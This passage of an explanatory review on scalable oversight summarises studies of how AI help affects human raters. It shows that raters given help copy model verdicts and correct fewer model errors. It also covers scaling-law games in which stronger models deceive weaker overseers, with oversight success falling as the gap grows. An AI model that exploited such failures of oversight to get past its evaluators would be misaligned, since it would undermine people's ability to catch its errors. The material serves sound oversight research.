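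Participants who read both arguments did better than the others where the model was wrong. This suggests that seeing the case for each answer makes people less likely to accept the model's errors, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirming.

The main experiment gave people more time and access to the web. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

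People with the guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.19). Neither group was more accurate than the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Participants tended to treat finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One explained a choice by writing that "more often than not, AI is correct".

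In the first wave of the experiment, people with guidance were slightly less accurate than the others (72% against 74%). The researchers offered the second wave a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. The difference between the groups disappeared, but accuracy stayed at about 75%.

These results are evidence against this particular form of help more than against help in general. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, so the findings about wrong answers are based on few cases. Experts who looked at those 12 thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues say little can be learned from their results about more sophisticated methods, such as debates with several rounds.

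Another ten people answered the questions using web searches and no AI system. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group was too small for firm conclusions and was not randomly assigned. Still, we would expect this pattern if seeing the model's answer pulls people's scores towards the model's own, whether they are good or bad at research.

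### Help that reduces people's corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a much larger scale in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception by an AI system, recognising unsafe plans and checking facts. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

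Their main measure, the opportunity, is the share of all items on which the human answer is right and the model's is wrong. The risk is the share on which the human answer is wrong and the model's is right. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two answers to trust would therefore be right 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0% of the time.

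This opportunity is probably larger than in everyday use, because the researchers chose tasks on which a test model was right less than 70% of the time. But human errors overlapped less with either model's errors than the two models' errors overlapped with each other, so a human rater adds something that a second AI model from another company does not.

The researchers tried two forms of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares each form of help with the model that provided it. The last row and the figures for items the model got right are derived from the study's other results.

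| Measure | No help, compared with Sonnet | Three possible answers from Sonnet | No help, compared with Gemini | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Accuracy if one always knew whom to trust | 78% | 72% | 77% | 71% |

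Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected the models' errors far less often. With the smaller questions, average accuracy rose by two points, while the best result possible from combining people with the model fell by about five. In one task, people judged whether an AI agent's detailed plan was safe. They recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but 81.2% and 84.9% with the two forms of help.

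The details suggest why. People saw Sonnet's suggestions in random order and without confidence levels, so that they would not just take the first. Yet when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion seldom picked the right one (11% on a test of deception and 16% on a test of emotional intelligence). With the smaller questions, people often had little to add. On a test of cultural knowledge, for example, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

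These comparisons are observational, because the researchers recruited people for each condition in separate studies and their records do not show random assignment. On the unsafe plans, for example, 11 people worked without help and 43 with the smaller questions. The conditions may therefore have attracted people of different ability. A difference in ability alone would not easily explain the results, because a weaker group should do worse on all kinds of item. People with help did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, which is the pattern that copying would produce.

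The quality of the help also matters. Neither assistant could search the web, but the versions of the models used for comparison could do so on the factual tasks. Sonnet's suggestions reduced human accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26 points, but both forms of help raised it by more than 30 points on a test about bias and fairness. The average changes therefore combine large gains and losses on particular tasks.

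A good rule for choosing between human and machine answers could still use the remaining corrections. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, model, form of help and measure of confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. The models' confidence predicted their errors only moderately well, and agreement among the raters was a weaker predictor of when people were right.

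### Showing evidence without a verdict

Help does not necessarily reduce corrections. Jain and colleagues gave raters different parts of a machine judge's work and separated the low-confidence sentences the judge had marked correctly from those it had marked wrongly.

Search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the machine was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, a difference that may be due to chance. Adding the machine's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the machine was right, but significantly reduced it when the machine was wrong. Showing raters two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, made no measurable difference in either situation, perhaps because raters ignored them.

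The display that raised average accuracy most was thus also the only one that improved people's judgements without leading them to make fewer corrections. But in the later round, when practised raters no longer benefited from the quotations, showing the machine's verdict and confidence along with everything else made them less accurate than they were without help. A developer would therefore have to keep testing the help as raters learn.

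Xu and colleagues found that showing people possible answers did less harm. On the questions where a model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain may be due to chance. Without help, people answered only 28% of these questions correctly, so they probably had few right answers to lose.

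### When the gap in ability grows

Each of these experiments tests one model or a few. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. AI models of different strengths played four games in which one model tried to deceive or outwit another that was trying to stop it. In one game, the overseer had to find hidden faults in a computer program, and in another, it had to judge a debate.

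The researchers estimated how skill at each game depends on a model's general ability. They then calculated the chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is much stronger than its overseer, allowing for a chain in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. At a gap that would give the stronger player odds of about 10 to 1 under the chess rating formula, the chance was about 50% in debate and roughly 10% in the other games. It fell further at larger gaps.

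Debate looked better because more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at deceiving them. However, Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard. The more capable judges may have known more of the answers and not needed the debate. The percentages do not predict how well people would oversee a real system, because they depend on each game's rules and all the players were AI models. The results still show that the same gap in ability can be manageable on one task and overwhelming on another.

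### Reconciling these results with the success of debate

Debate improved human participants' judgements in Carro and colleagues' study, and criticism made some AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' study less likely to approve wrong solutions. These results are compatible with the failures above because the experiments differed in what evaluators saw and could check.

In many debate experiments, the AI systems argue for assigned sides, so judges gain nothing by deferring to AI in general. Recchia and colleagues instead showed people an answer from a model that was usually right and told them so. This is a harder test because always agreeing already scores 75%. It is also closer to many real situations, in which the evaluator has seen the system's answer or can guess it. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any new method with this baseline, called open consultancy, in which the AI system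 argues for the answer it favours.

But knowing the system's answer cannot be the whole explanation. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' study also saw the solution they were judging, yet criticism helped those who checked a better critic's specific objections. The people in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment instead received a list of topics to research, most of which did not lead to the error. Finding that several parts of an answer are correct can make a person more confident in it without helping them find the error.

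Help therefore seems most likely to work when it gives evaluators a specific reason to doubt a wrong answer and they can test that reason themselves. Quotations and sound criticisms can provide such reasons, whereas a verdict with a persuasive explanation mostly encourages evaluators to copy the verdict.

Whether help works is much less clear when the evaluator can't test the reason either. Carro and colleagues' experiment on unfamiliar topics comes closest to showing that it does, but accuracy after a debate was only 57.6%. In the running example, help of this strength would leave raters wrong on about two fifths of the questions they misunderstand.

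### A trial that would decide between the explanations

A randomised trial could show whether criticism improves human judgement when people already know what a usually reliable AI system thinks. The questions would need answers that experts or a program could confirm, and the errors should be ones the system makes naturally. Everyone would first answer each question without help and state their confidence. Researchers would then assign people at random to one of three groups:

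1. The first group sees the system's answer and its argument.
2. The second group sees the same, plus a critic's strongest objection.
3. The third group sees an argument for each answer, without learning which answer the system favours.

The main result would be the share of the system's wrong answers that each group rejects. The researchers would also count rejected right answers, because a critic that merely makes people suspicious would increase rejections of both. Detecting a rise from 35% to 45% in the rejection of wrong answers, with 90% probability, takes about 500 wrong answers per group. If the system is right 75% of the time, each group must judge 2,000 answers, or 6,000 across the three groups. At 20 minutes per answer, that is 2,000 hours, slightly more than the roughly 1,700 planned for Recchia and colleagues' main experiment. The trial should use 2,000 different questions so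 that the result does not depend on a small number of the system's errors.

If the second group rejects more wrong answers than the first but no more right ones, criticism works even when people know the system's answer. If only the third group improves, developers should hide that answer from evaluators where they can. If neither group improves, the benefit in earlier debate experiments probably depends on judges who can better check the arguments, or on tasks where deferring to the AI system is a poor strategy.

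The answers people gave before receiving help would show who benefits. If only people who were right at first improve, help is stopping them from abandoning what they know. If people who were confidently wrong also improve, help can correct misconceptions like those in the running example. Repeating the trial with a stronger AI system and harder questions, but evaluators of the same ability, would show whether help still works as the gap between the evaluators and the AI grows.
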